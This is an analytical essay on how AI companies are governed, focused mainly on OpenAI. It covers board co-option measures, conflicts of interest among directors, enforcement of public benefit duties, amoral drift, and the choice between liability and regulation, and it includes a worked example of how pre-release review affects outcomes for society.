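Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, proposed a simple measure of how far a chief executive has shaped a board. They call a director "co-opted" if that person joined after the chief executive took office:

co-option = co-opted directors ÷ all directors

The measure runs from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.47 across about 18,000 company-years of data on American companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1996 to 2010, even though 69% of directors counted as independent under the usual tests.

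Boards with more co-opted directors supervised chief executives less closely. At a company with average co-option, the chief executive was noticeably more likely to be forced out when the share price was poor. That link weakened by almost two-thirds when co-option rose by one standard deviation (0.32), and it nearly disappeared on a fully co-opted board. Chief executives with co-opted boards also earned more, though their pay was no more closely tied to performance, and their companies spent more on buildings and equipment.

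The usual measure of independence explained little of the difference in how closely boards supervised executives. Independent directors who joined before the chief executive were associated with closer supervision, while those who joined afterwards behaved much like insiders.

Coles and colleagues also tested whether the relationship was causal, using new stock exchange rules from 2002 that made companies without a majority of independent directors appoint some. Those directors joined under a sitting chief executive, so a reform meant to strengthen boards also made them more co-opted. The main results mostly held in this test. However, the researchers counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced, which must include some people who left voluntarily. Like the studies of distant directors, theirs did not measure harm to outsiders.

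The same calculation is possible for OpenAI. GeekWire listed eight directors of the OpenAI Foundation in May 2026, and the foundation has since announced three more.

| Director | Background | Joined | Co-opted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | 2018 | No |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | November 2023 | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Yes |
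| Nicole Seligman | Former Sony executive | March 2024 | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Rejoined March 2024 | Left out |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | June 2024 | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist | August 2024 | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | January 2025 | Yes |
| David Vélez | Founder of the digital bank Nubank | July 2026 | Yes |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | July 2026 | Yes |
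| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | September 2026 | Yes |

Nine of the ten directors other than Altman joined during or after his return, so co-option is 0.90. Including Altman's seat in the board's size lowers it to 0.82. Coles and colleagues also weight the measure by years of service. OpenAI scores about 0.65 on that version because D'Angelo has served so long, compared with an average of 0.31 in their sample. On the board of the business itself, where Kolter and Christiano are only observers, the unweighted figure is 0.88.

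The count is the same whether it starts from Altman's return or from 2019, when he first became chief executive, because D'Angelo joined the board before both dates. Starting from 2019 also allows a comparison with the board that dismissed Altman. Of his five fellow directors, only Toner had joined after 2019, a share of 0.20. The crisis replaced a board that Altman had mostly not shaped with one whose members had almost all joined after he became chief executive.

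The number doesn't show whether any individual director will defer to the chief executive. Toner was co-opted by this definition but voted to dismiss Altman. Christiano has publicly questioned whether the industry's safeguards are good enough. The measure also doesn't show who wanted a particular director. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read the appointments of Vélez and Vince as preparation for a stock market listing, which would be a reason to choose bankers whatever they thought of Altman.

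Expertise is a separate concern. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI in 2023, testified that the directors who arrived after the crisis lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. When a lawyer asked Nadella why none of his candidates had a safety background, he said he had not thought safety was the problem. Kolter and Christiano have since supplied some of the missing experience.

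### Setting the agenda

Directors can vote only on matters brought to them, and a chief executive often decides which matters are important enough to bring. The executive can avoid a vote by describing a decision as routine.

The directors discovered the release of ChatGPT on Twitter. Altman described it as a "research preview" built on existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about this one. Even if his account is accurate, it means that one executive decided the board had nothing to consider. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen this way, while Toner testified that she was used to the board being poorly informed.

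Murati testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe this was true, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. If a model can skip that review, the directors lose a body that might have raised a concern. The allegation rests on Murati's recollection, and Altman denies being dishonest.

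An independent chair who writes the agenda would help, and OpenAI now has one in Taylor. Coles and colleagues found that chief executives who also chaired their boards were less likely to be forced out, though this may be partly because boards give the chair to people they already trust. The company also needs a written list of decisions that must go to the board. The list needs careful wording, because a rule covering only new models could have missed ChatGPT. A list based on the number of likely users or on test results would be harder to avoid.

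### Pay and shares

Directors have more to lose from confronting executives if their own money depends on the outcome. A director with valuable shares may avoid a public fight that would lower the share price. One who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with the chief executive. Directors can move into such jobs. Fidji Simo joined OpenAI's board in March 2024, became one of its senior executives the following year, and is no longer a director. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected her votes.

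Sutskever's position in 2023 was more difficult because he was a director, a senior employee and a shareholder. By May 2026 his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to Arise News. He voted to dismiss Altman despite his financial interest in the company, and changed sides only when it seemed likely to collapse, which would have destroyed both the mission he cared about and much of his wealth. He testified that he changed sides to protect the mission, but he also had a financial reason to do so, and nobody else can tell how much that mattered.

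Paying directors a fixed cash fee, giving them no shares, and making them wait before they can take a job at the company would remove most of this pressure. It would also make directors harder to recruit, because many of the people who understand frontier models best already own shares in a company that builds them.

### Social ties

People tend to accept a friend or relative's explanations and find it hard to accuse that person of misleading them. The standard tests of independence catch family and business connections but usually miss friendships. Anthropic's board chair, Daniela Amodei, is publicly known to be the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. This matters because a chair normally leads any discussion about replacing the chief executive.

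A director's tie to someone outside the company can matter too. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that one witness at the trial was a former OpenAI director who is also the mother of some of Musk's children. An independence test limited to her links to OpenAI's management would have missed that connection.

Companies can require directors to disclose close friendships and shared investments, and can bar anyone with ties to the chief executive from voting on the chief executive's pay or dismissal. It's harder to deal with people who think alike. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor whose analysis Board Agenda summarised in December 2023, argued that AI companies' boards need "cognitive distance", meaning directors who see the risks differently from the developers. He thought OpenAI's old board may have had too many AI experts for this, and its new one too many mainstream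 business people. He also argued that independent directors also need an incentive to pursue their company's social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions.

### Voting control

A chief executive who controls most of the votes can replace directors who object. In 2017, OpenAI's founders discussed giving Musk that kind of power in a for-profit subsidiary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He would have held a majority interest and appointed four of 12 directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would each have had one seat.

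Musk told the jury that his majority was meant to shrink quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that Musk would not sign a contract saying so. When the others asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk apparently suggested that it might pass to his children. The plan fell through. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, will have a narrow majority on most shareholder votes. Some American states are also changing their laws in ways that favour controlling founders.

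Investors can gain similar power without choosing any directors. Under Microsoft's 2019 investment agreement, OpenAI needed approval for major decisions, such as a merger or a change of structure, from limited partners who had together contributed more than half of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could veto these decisions.

The simplest protections are an expiry date on founders' extra votes and a separate body that can appoint directors without the founders' agreement. That body has to be separate in practice. The OpenAI Foundation can replace every director of the business, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the business's board, so most of them would be deciding whether to replace themselves.

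### The threat to leave

Staff and investors who were ready to follow Altman decided the outcome of OpenAI's crisis. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, their threat to follow him reduced *R*, the value of the company under anyone else, without changing anyone's view of his ability. Suppose a chief executive is worth $100 million a year and a successor would normally be worth $90 million. If the successor would be worth only $20 million after most of the staff had left, the chief executive's leverage rises from $10 million to $80 million. Dismissing Altman could therefore have been very expensive even after a bad year.

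The directors tried to find an alternative. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that board members had explored a merger with Anthropic, which might have given OpenAI new leadership and some researchers a reason to stay. He said he was not enthusiastic about the idea.

The threat to leave could work even if individual employees were not devoted to Altman. If enough colleagues seemed likely to go, staying meant holding shares in a failing company. Microsoft's offer made leaving much safer. Nadella called the offer a choice "in a world of bad choices" and said his greater fear was that the researchers would join a competitor. The board lost even though each party could act sensibly in its own interest.

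Better preparation might have changed the result. The directors could have briefed a willing successor and given staff a fuller explanation without exposing their sources. They could also have spoken to Microsoft earlier, although Microsoft might have warned Altman. Over a longer period, a company can reduce its dependence on one investor and ask its backers to agree not to hire its staff for some months after a change of leadership. Such an agreement could conflict with competition law, and it would limit employees' freedom to leave, which is worth protecting because staff can also use it against a reckless chief executive.

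### When deference makes sense

A board can agree with its chief executive most of the time without being captured. Overruling executives who understand the AI models better could reduce safety. Directors may also sensibly check less after watching an executive make sound decisions for ten years, because they learn less from examining the next one. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive may tell a trusted board more and get better advice in return.

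Expertise justifies deference only on the subjects it covers. Altman's knowledge of AI was a good reason to listen to him about what a model could do, but not to accept his word on whether he had been candid with the board or to let him help choose the people who would investigate that. Directors should also be suspicious of the expertise argument when the company's own safety researchers disagree with the chief executive, because a board that sides with the chief executive over other experts is deferring to rank.

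Counting how often a board refuses plans would not distinguish a board that defers to executives from one they have captured. Executives who expect a refusal may improve a plan before they present it, so a strong board could approve everything it sees. Changes made to plans after directors asked questions would be more useful evidence. Minutes could show whether directors recorded their own reasons or repeated management's, and whether they heard from anyone the chief executive had not selected. It would also help to know whether directors who disagreed kept their seats.

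The best test of whether a board is captured or defers to executives for good reasons would follow Coles and colleagues, who looked at whether bad results changed what a board did. For an AI company, that would mean comparing the board's decisions after worrying safety tests with its decisions after reassuring ones. Worse results should make a board that defers for good reasons harder to persuade, but would make little difference to a captured board. AI companies publish many of their test results when they release a model, but rarely publish what their directors asked for or changed.

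## Whether directors' and auditors' own goals displace the public interest

Directors who are independent of the chief executive may still do little for the public. Keeping executives out of nominations and pay decisions can reduce board capture, where directors defer to executives. But it doesn't change directors' and auditors' own goals, which may have little to do with risks to public welfare.

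In a hypothetical case, a board is deciding whether to delay an AI model that might help criminals break into hospital computers. A director from an investment fund asks how a delay would affect the share price. Another, worried about lawsuits, asks whether the minutes show a proper discussion. A third is publicly known for supporting innovation and doesn't want to be seen holding it up. The outside auditor hopes for another contract next year and presents a list of completed checks. None of them is deferring to the chief executive, and they may even reach the right decision, but nobody has asked how many hospitals are exposed.

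### Whom directors must serve

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors must put stockholders first. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, give the example of the chocolate maker Hershey, whose directors may not rank profit below other goals even though a charitable trust controls the company. In practice, though, courts rarely object when directors sacrifice profit modestly or occasionally, and a board can usually defend spending on safety as good for the company in the long run.

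Directors of a public benefit corporation can make such sacrifices openly because they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's stated benefit is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

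The statute doesn't specify how much weight directors should give each of the three interests. Fried and Reiter note that directors could weigh them equally, or give profit 20% and the others 40% each. Anthropic's directors could also put investors first every time. OpenAI's directors have less freedom because its charter requires them to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions.

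Courts are unlikely to correct a bad balance. Directors satisfy the law if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Even a director who fails this test will usually owe no damages unless there was a conflict of interest. Fried and Reiter found no Delaware case that explains how to strike the balance.

Some scholars therefore doubt that the legal form adds much. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that the business judgment rule already protects most ordinary directors who take outsiders into account. The form probably matters most to a board that wants to give up a lot of profit, publicly and for years, because it permits that choice. It puts little pressure on an unwilling board to do the same.

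### Who can enforce the balance

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement in section 365(a), and most own too few shares to do so. Section 367 of Delaware's company law, *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*, requires the plaintiffs to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

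OpenAI is not listed, and investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, so the 2% stake needed to sue its directors would be worth about $17 billion. Anthropic's stock market listing lowered its threshold to $2 million. A university endowment that cares about AI safety could now afford to bring a case against Anthropic's directors, though it would probably lose because the legal test is so lenient towards them.

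Members of the public have no such right. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by an AI model may be able to sue for the injury under other laws, but cannot ask a court to decide whether the directors gave safety enough weight. A practical reason for this is that when the stated beneficiary is humanity, letting every beneficiary sue would create billions of possible plaintiffs, many of whom want opposite things.

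Investors have a financial reason to sue when they think the board gave up too much profit, but not when they think it gave up too little, because they would then be paying legal fees to lower the value of their own shares.

Because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can also step in if the foundation's directors neglect its mission. Senior OpenAI executives must be available to meet those officials at least quarterly, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Fried and Reiter suspect that the officials may lack the will, the means or the political clout to do much. Before the restructuring, Roberto Tallarita's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) had already warned that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves could be a fatal mistake.

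### When only the paperwork counts

Fear of lawsuits gives directors a strong reason to keep good records. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that directors can become personally liable for poor oversight of an AI tool before the company even switches it on. Delaware treats a serious failure of oversight as disloyalty, which a company's charter cannot excuse. A director's natural defence is to show that a committee met, received a report and discussed it. Such records have some value, since a director who must sign off on a hacking test will probably at least look at the results. But they protect the director even if the review could not have found a problem.

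The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, rewarding those tasks draws effort away from the others. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, may neglect what the test leaves out.

A safety committee can also measure only part of its work. Checking that every required test and signature exists leaves a record, but the committee may have nothing to show for an afternoon spent looking for unforeseen harm by talking to junior staff, reading raw results and asking what the tests don't cover.

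In a simplified version of the model, the committee has 100 hours. It spends *d* hours on documented compliance and *s* hours searching for unforeseen harm. Its members choose the split that gives them the most of:

(*p* × *d*) + (*q* × *s*) − (*d*² + *s*²) ÷ 2

Here *p* and *q* are the rewards for an hour of each task, which could be money, legal protection or praise. The last part is tedium, which grows as members spend longer on the same task. Because *d* and *s* must add up to 100, the best split for the members is:

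*d* = 50 + (*p* − *q*) ÷ 2

*s* = 50 − (*p* − *q*) ÷ 2

When compliance and searching earn equal rewards, the committee spends 50 hours on each. If an hour of compliance earns 60 points and an hour of searching earns nothing, it spends 80 hours on compliance and 20 on searching. If an hour of compliance earns 100 points and searching still earns nothing, it stops searching.

If each hour of compliance prevents 2 units of harm and each hour of searching prevents 5, the even split prevents 100 + 250 = 350 units and the 80–20 split prevents 160 + 100 = 260. A committee that moves from the even split to the 80–20 split therefore prevents about a quarter less harm, but anyone reading its files would think it had improved because it did 60% more documented work.

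Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can be better than a bonus when an important task cannot be measured. They also saw an advantage in giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An AI company could have its compliance staff keep the records and reserve the committee's 100 hours for searching.

Members who care about preventing harm for its own sake would also help. If they value an hour of searching at 40 points, they spend 40 hours on it even when compliance still earns 60. The two tasks don't always compete, because a routine check can turn up an odd result that starts a search. Rewarding the check then helps with both.

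OpenAI's two safety policies create a similar temptation. Not For Private Gain notes that California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of the newer policy, but not for violations of the older one, the Preparedness Framework. The newer policy mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, while the older one also covers those it uses internally. A legal team with limited time would concentrate on the newer policy. OpenAI hasn't abandoned the older one, though. In August 2026 it paused some work on its Astra model, which it had not yet released, after finding that the model might have reached the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability.

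Auditors face the same problem whenever a contract lists what they must examine, particularly if the company they examine pays them. They earn their fee by completing the list, and if they spend a week on a concern that isn't on it, they may find nothing, annoy the client and lose next year's work.

### The OpenAI Foundation's money

The OpenAI Foundation supervises a company that provides nearly all the foundation's wealth. The foundation's 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI then raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain calculates that if all the money bought new shares, the stake shrank to about 22% but rose in value to about $190 billion.

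A delay that reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion would therefore cost the Foundation more than $2 billion. In March, the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The directors would not lose this money personally, but they decide which causes receive it. Fried and Reiter suggest that this gives them a reason, at the margin, to prefer profit, because a richer foundation gives its directors more influence.

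A director could also have an unselfish motive for favouring release. The Foundation funds work on curing diseases, among other things, and a director could sincerely believe that releasing a model earlier would save more lives through grants than it would endanger. That belief would be hard to test, and it would always be a reason to release the model.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares (OpenAI has not disclosed how many) if OpenAI's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed and could bias the Safety and Security Committee. The company was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so the target is roughly $5 trillion, which requires growth of about 17% a year. Delaying one model by two months would hardly affect the chance of reaching that. The warrant is more worrying when the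 decision is whether to abandon a profitable kind of AI.

Charities control other large companies without much conflict. The trust that controls Hershey uses its income to support a school, and the foundation behind the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk pays for medical research. Both need their companies to make money, so their interests are much the same as other investors'. The OpenAI Foundation is different because its mission may require it to give up profit.

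In practice it could still come to resemble the others. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the Foundation had its own safety researchers, so he may only have been describing its staff. Even so, as of September 2026 the Foundation had no publicly known employees dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired several people to give away money.

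### Directors with two jobs

The nine people who sit on both OpenAI boards have two sets of duties. As Foundation directors, they must serve the mission and the public. As company directors, they must weigh the mission against investors' financial interests, except on safety and security matters. The same person may approve a merger as a company director and then have to decide, as a Foundation director, whether to veto it.

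OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require these directors to attend annual training on their separate duties. Training can help directors recognise a conflict, but they still bring the same opinions to both roles. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation has its own lawyers. Separate lawyers would be a useful protection, because lawyers who work for both the Foundation and the company are poorly placed to advise one to resist the other.

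The overlap lets directors who sit on both boards hear about the company's plans early, and executives don't need to brief them twice. The agreements allowed the overlap but required at least one director besides Zico Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. Paul Christiano's appointment in September appears to have met that requirement.

By Not For Private Gain's count, six directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince each run a bank that OpenAI features on its website as a customer. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's Quora is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Sam Altman has invested in some of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.

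As customers, Vélez and Vince have good reason to care about security, because a bank that relies on an AI model would suffer quickly if the model leaked account details. They have less reason to care whether the model helps a stranger attack somebody else. They might also want lower prices or early access to better models, and a cautious board could make both harder to get.

There is no public evidence that any of these ties has changed a vote. Kolter testified that the safety committee had formally asked for delays to two model releases and had met no resistance. Taylor promised in 2024 to step aside from decisions where Sierra's interests might overlap with OpenAI's. But OpenAI's own board judges whether a relationship compromises a director's independence, and the company has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. Because six of the 11 directors are involved, the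 board may also struggle to find enough people to decide once the conflicted ones have stepped aside.

### The "amoral drift" argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to mean a company's gradual loss of its social commitments under market pressure. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) applies this idea to OpenAI. Tallarita thinks that such problems are likely in any company that needs private money.

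Hart and Zingales were describing companies with many small shareholders. Suppose a clean factory's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $110. One shareholder would give up $30 to prevent the pollution. But the chance that this shareholder's choice will decide the outcome is perhaps one in 100,000, so refusing the offer means losing $10 with almost no effect on pollution. Everyone therefore sells, including people who hate pollution. Directors who expect such a bid may start polluting first, to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

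According to Board Agenda, Tallarita concluded that a company with a serious social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives, and that nobody has yet designed a structure that reliably prevents a company from drifting from that purpose. He thought good governance might help for a while, but that only governments could manage the risk of catastrophe.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter adapts the argument to AI companies, which were not then publicly traded and faced little risk of a hostile takeover. OpenAI and Anthropic had both weakened the power of ordinary shareholders. They had also given valuable shares to what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", those the companies could not do without, mainly their researchers and the large technology companies that supplied their computing power.

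Ordinary employees want their employer to be stable, because they may lose their jobs if a risky project fails. But employees with shares can gain enormously if the project succeeds. OpenAI's valuation nearly tripled to $80 billion in the year to February 2024, when staff were able to sell some of their shares. AI researchers also had little fear of unemployment, since competitors were eager to hire them. A board will struggle to ignore most of its research staff if they want faster growth, though it can ignore a small shareholder who wants the same.

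The chapter's explanation of what happened inside OpenAI in November 2023 is, by its own account, speculative, and it is hard to distinguish from other explanations, such as loyalty to Altman or anger at the board's secrecy. Later events support it better. In 2025 OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits, and Fried and Reiter report that this was apparently in part because the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on the change. OpenAI had also planned to end the charity's control of the company, but dropped the plan after talks with the two attorneys general. The company gave way to investors on the cap but kept the charity's control when public officials intervened, which fits Tallarita's view that companies need an outside check.

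Competition can also cause drift. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 report that Anthropic had relaxed its policy of pausing work on models it considered dangerous, and would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Directors with no shares and no ties to investors could have made the same choice, because they might reasonably think a pause achieves little if another company carries on.

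The chapter considers paying staff in shares that depend on meeting safety goals, but whoever measures safety would then control everyone's pay. According to research it cites, executives nearly always meet the environmental and social targets in their pay plans, which suggests that boards set easy targets. Such awards also usually pay out after three years, and some AI risks may take longer to appear. Another option is a loan that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission, which would dilute the existing owners' stakes. Few investors are likely to lend the sums AI companies need on those terms.

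### When safety pays

Companies often have financial reasons to make AI safe. Businesses avoid AI models that leak their data or delete their files, and an accident can lead to lawsuits, new laws and the loss of staff. Tallarita thought the best hope for private governance was to "strike an alliance with the profit motive". If he is right, a director who cares only about the share price may protect the public fairly well.

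How well a company's financial interest protects the public depends on how much of the harm the company would pay for. Suppose a delay costs $500 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the delay is worthwhile for society. A company that expected to bear 60% of the damage would count $600 million of it and choose to delay. If it expected to bear only 10%, it would count $100 million and release the model.

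A company's interests align more closely with the public's when harm falls on paying customers than when it falls on strangers. They align less closely in a very large disaster, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Better liability rules or compulsory insurance could raise the share of the damage that companies pay for, but neither would make a bankrupt company compensate its victims in full.

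Investors also live in the world their companies help create. Fried and Reiter doubt that a large majority of Anthropic's stockholders would oppose its directors if humanity were actually in danger. Their view is plausible when the danger is obvious to everyone. Before then, investors may disagree about whether it exists, and each small investor can assume their own vote won't matter, as in the example of the polluting factory.

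### Monitors who answer to nobody

Removing the profit motive creates another problem. Fried and Reiter call the people who can override investors for the sake of a mission "agents without principals", because nobody can dismiss them for doing the job badly. They may define the public interest in a way that few members of the public would accept.

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker known for its progressive politics. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to an independent board whose members would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. This worked quietly for about 20 years. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions of dollars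 in market value, though share prices move for many reasons. The directors hurt investors and also brought about the opposite of what the board wanted, because in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal. It endangered OpenAI's investors, and several safety-minded researchers later left. The comparison is weaker here because the directors' stated concern was Altman's honesty, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if they had done nothing. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that two cases are very few. Fried is connected to one of the disputes, having served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration over it.

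Fried and Reiter's argument is a good reason for investors to be careful, but a weaker one for the public to prefer directors whom investors can dismiss, since those directors would answer to people who mostly want a return on their money. Fried and Reiter take no position on whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society. They expect OpenAI's current directors to be more tempted to do too little for the mission than to do too much.

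Both dangers are greater when the mission is vague. "Benefits all of humanity" could justify releasing a model early to speed up medical research or withholding it for years. Campos and colleagues propose that regulators set a maximum acceptable risk. If regulators did so, and companies had to publish their reasons for judging that a model fell below it, directors would have less room to substitute their own goals.

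## Review before release compared with review after harm

Directors look for different things depending partly on whether they expect a review before a release (ex-ante) or after someone is harmed (ex-post). Even a review after harm can affect a release, because a board that expects a lawsuit has a reason to be careful beforehand.

### What each kind of review makes a board foresee

If a company builds a model that can copy anyone's voice from a short recording, a committee reviewing it before release has to work out how people might misuse it. The members will want to know how many people criminals could fool, whether banks could detect the fake voices, and how much a few more weeks of work on the safeguards would help. They have no victims to question, and they must divide their attention among many kinds of misuse, most of which will never happen.

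A board worried mainly about lawsuits would ask whether a pensioner who lost her savings could prove which company's model produced the voice, and whether a court would blame the company or the criminal. These questions are sensible, but they focus the board on harm that somebody could trace and afford to sue over. If the model cost a million people $20 each, few of them would sue unless a lawyer could combine their claims.

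Reviewers who act after harm have better evidence than those who act before release. They know what went wrong, and a court can make the company hand over emails that its directors never saw. They also have hindsight, which makes accidents seem easier to predict than they were. Directors who fear being judged this way may focus on preventing a repeat of the last accident, because a second failure of the same kind is the hardest to excuse. Since the Hugging Face hack, every AI company has had a strong reason to watch its hacking tests closely, but the next serious harm may not involve hacking.

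### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability makes firms pay for harm after they cause it, while regulation makes them follow safety rules beforehand. Shavell argued that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

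A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows how inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit weaken a firm's incentives. In the model, a firm spends *x* on care. More care lowers *p*(*x*), the chance of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the combined cost of care and expected harm:

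*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

A firm that faces only liability instead minimises:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *q* is the chance that someone sues after an accident, *y* is the value of the firm's assets, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The two expressions match only if a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full. Otherwise the firm will generally take too little care.

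An AI company's assets are hard to value. Much of OpenAI's value, for example, depends on future profits. A disaster large enough to produce an enormous claim would probably also destroy many of those profits, making the company less able to pay the claim.

The chance of a lawsuit may also be low. Shavell observed that victims may not sue when harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread over many people, as with some health and environmental risks. Much of the harm from AI is both hard to trace and spread over many people.

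Firms usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which favours liability. In the model, each firm knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how potential harm varies across firms. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for all firms, and the best one suits a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little. For example, requiring a month of testing for every AI model would waste time on a simple translation tool, and a month might be far too short for a model that can find security flaws.

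This argument is weaker for frontier models, because even their developers don't understand them well. Shavell also considered a regulator who knows something about the risk that firms don't. If firms underestimate the danger, they take even less care under liability, and the regulator can correct for their mistake by setting a stricter standard. A public body that collected incident reports from every AI company might be able to make that correction.

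Either approach could cost more to run. Lawsuits are expensive but happen only after harm, whereas every model has to go through a review before release, including the many that would never have hurt anyone.

Shavell thought that societies had, broadly, chosen sensibly between liability and regulation. They mostly leave everyday accidents to liability and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. By the same reasoning, liability could deal with much of the ordinary harm that AI models do to paying customers, who know which company to sue and roughly how much they lost. The case for review before release is much stronger where the harm could exceed the company's assets or where nobody could trace it.

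A board committee has some of the advantages of both systems. It can act before release, as a regulator would, and can in principle learn everything the company knows. But its members belong to a company that expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes. The committee therefore protects the public only if it asks for more care than the company's financial interest alone would justify.

### A worked case

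Some invented numbers show how much the quality of a review matters. Suppose each model that a company releases earns 100 in profit, and 2% of models are dangerous. A dangerous model does 10,000 of harm if the company releases it. The company can pay at most 1,000, and victims sue successfully half the time, so its expected payment per model is:

0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10

The company releases the model because its profit of 100 exceeds its own expected cost. But the total expected harm is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200, so even after counting the company's profit, the expected net loss to society is 100.

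Suppose a review costs 5 per model, stops 80% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones. Of every 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous. The review stops 16 of these and blocks 49 of the 980 safe models, so the company releases 935. The table compares this with no review and with a captured review, which stops only 20% of dangerous models.

| | No review | Good review | Captured review |
|---|---|---|---|
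| Dangerous models released, per 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Safe models blocked, per 1,000 | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Average profit per model | 100 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| Average harm per model | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Cost of review per model | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Society's gain or loss per model | −100 | +48.5 | −70.3 |

The good review turns an expected loss of 100 into a gain of 48.5. If the review is captured, the expected result is a loss of 70.3, although the review costs the same and blocks just as many safe models. A captured review is still better than none, but society would do better if the company released nothing. The review has to catch about 56% of dangerous models to break even.

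The company would not choose the good review voluntarily. Without it, the company expects to keep 100 − 10 = 90. With it, the company earns 93.5 on average, pays 5 for the review and expects to pay 2 in damages, which leaves 86.5. The review therefore costs the company 3.5 but makes society better off by 148.5. A small penalty for skipping the review would change the company's decision, as long as the penalty was certain.

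Making the company richer would help less. If it could pay the full 10,000, its expected payment would rise only to 100, because victims would still win just half the time. The company would then break even on a release with an expected harm of 200.

The case treats the company's profit as a model's only benefit. If customers also gained 150 from each release, releasing every model unchecked would be worth 50 to society, but the good review would still be worth much more, about 189. A harder problem is that nobody knows what share of frontier models are dangerous or how many of those the existing tests would catch, so a real committee could not show that it had passed the break-even point.

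### The Caremark duty

Shareholders can also ask a Delaware court to review how directors supervised a company. Lawyers call the directors' obligation the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over allegations of illegal payments to doctors. The judge in that case warned that such claims would be among the hardest in company law to win.

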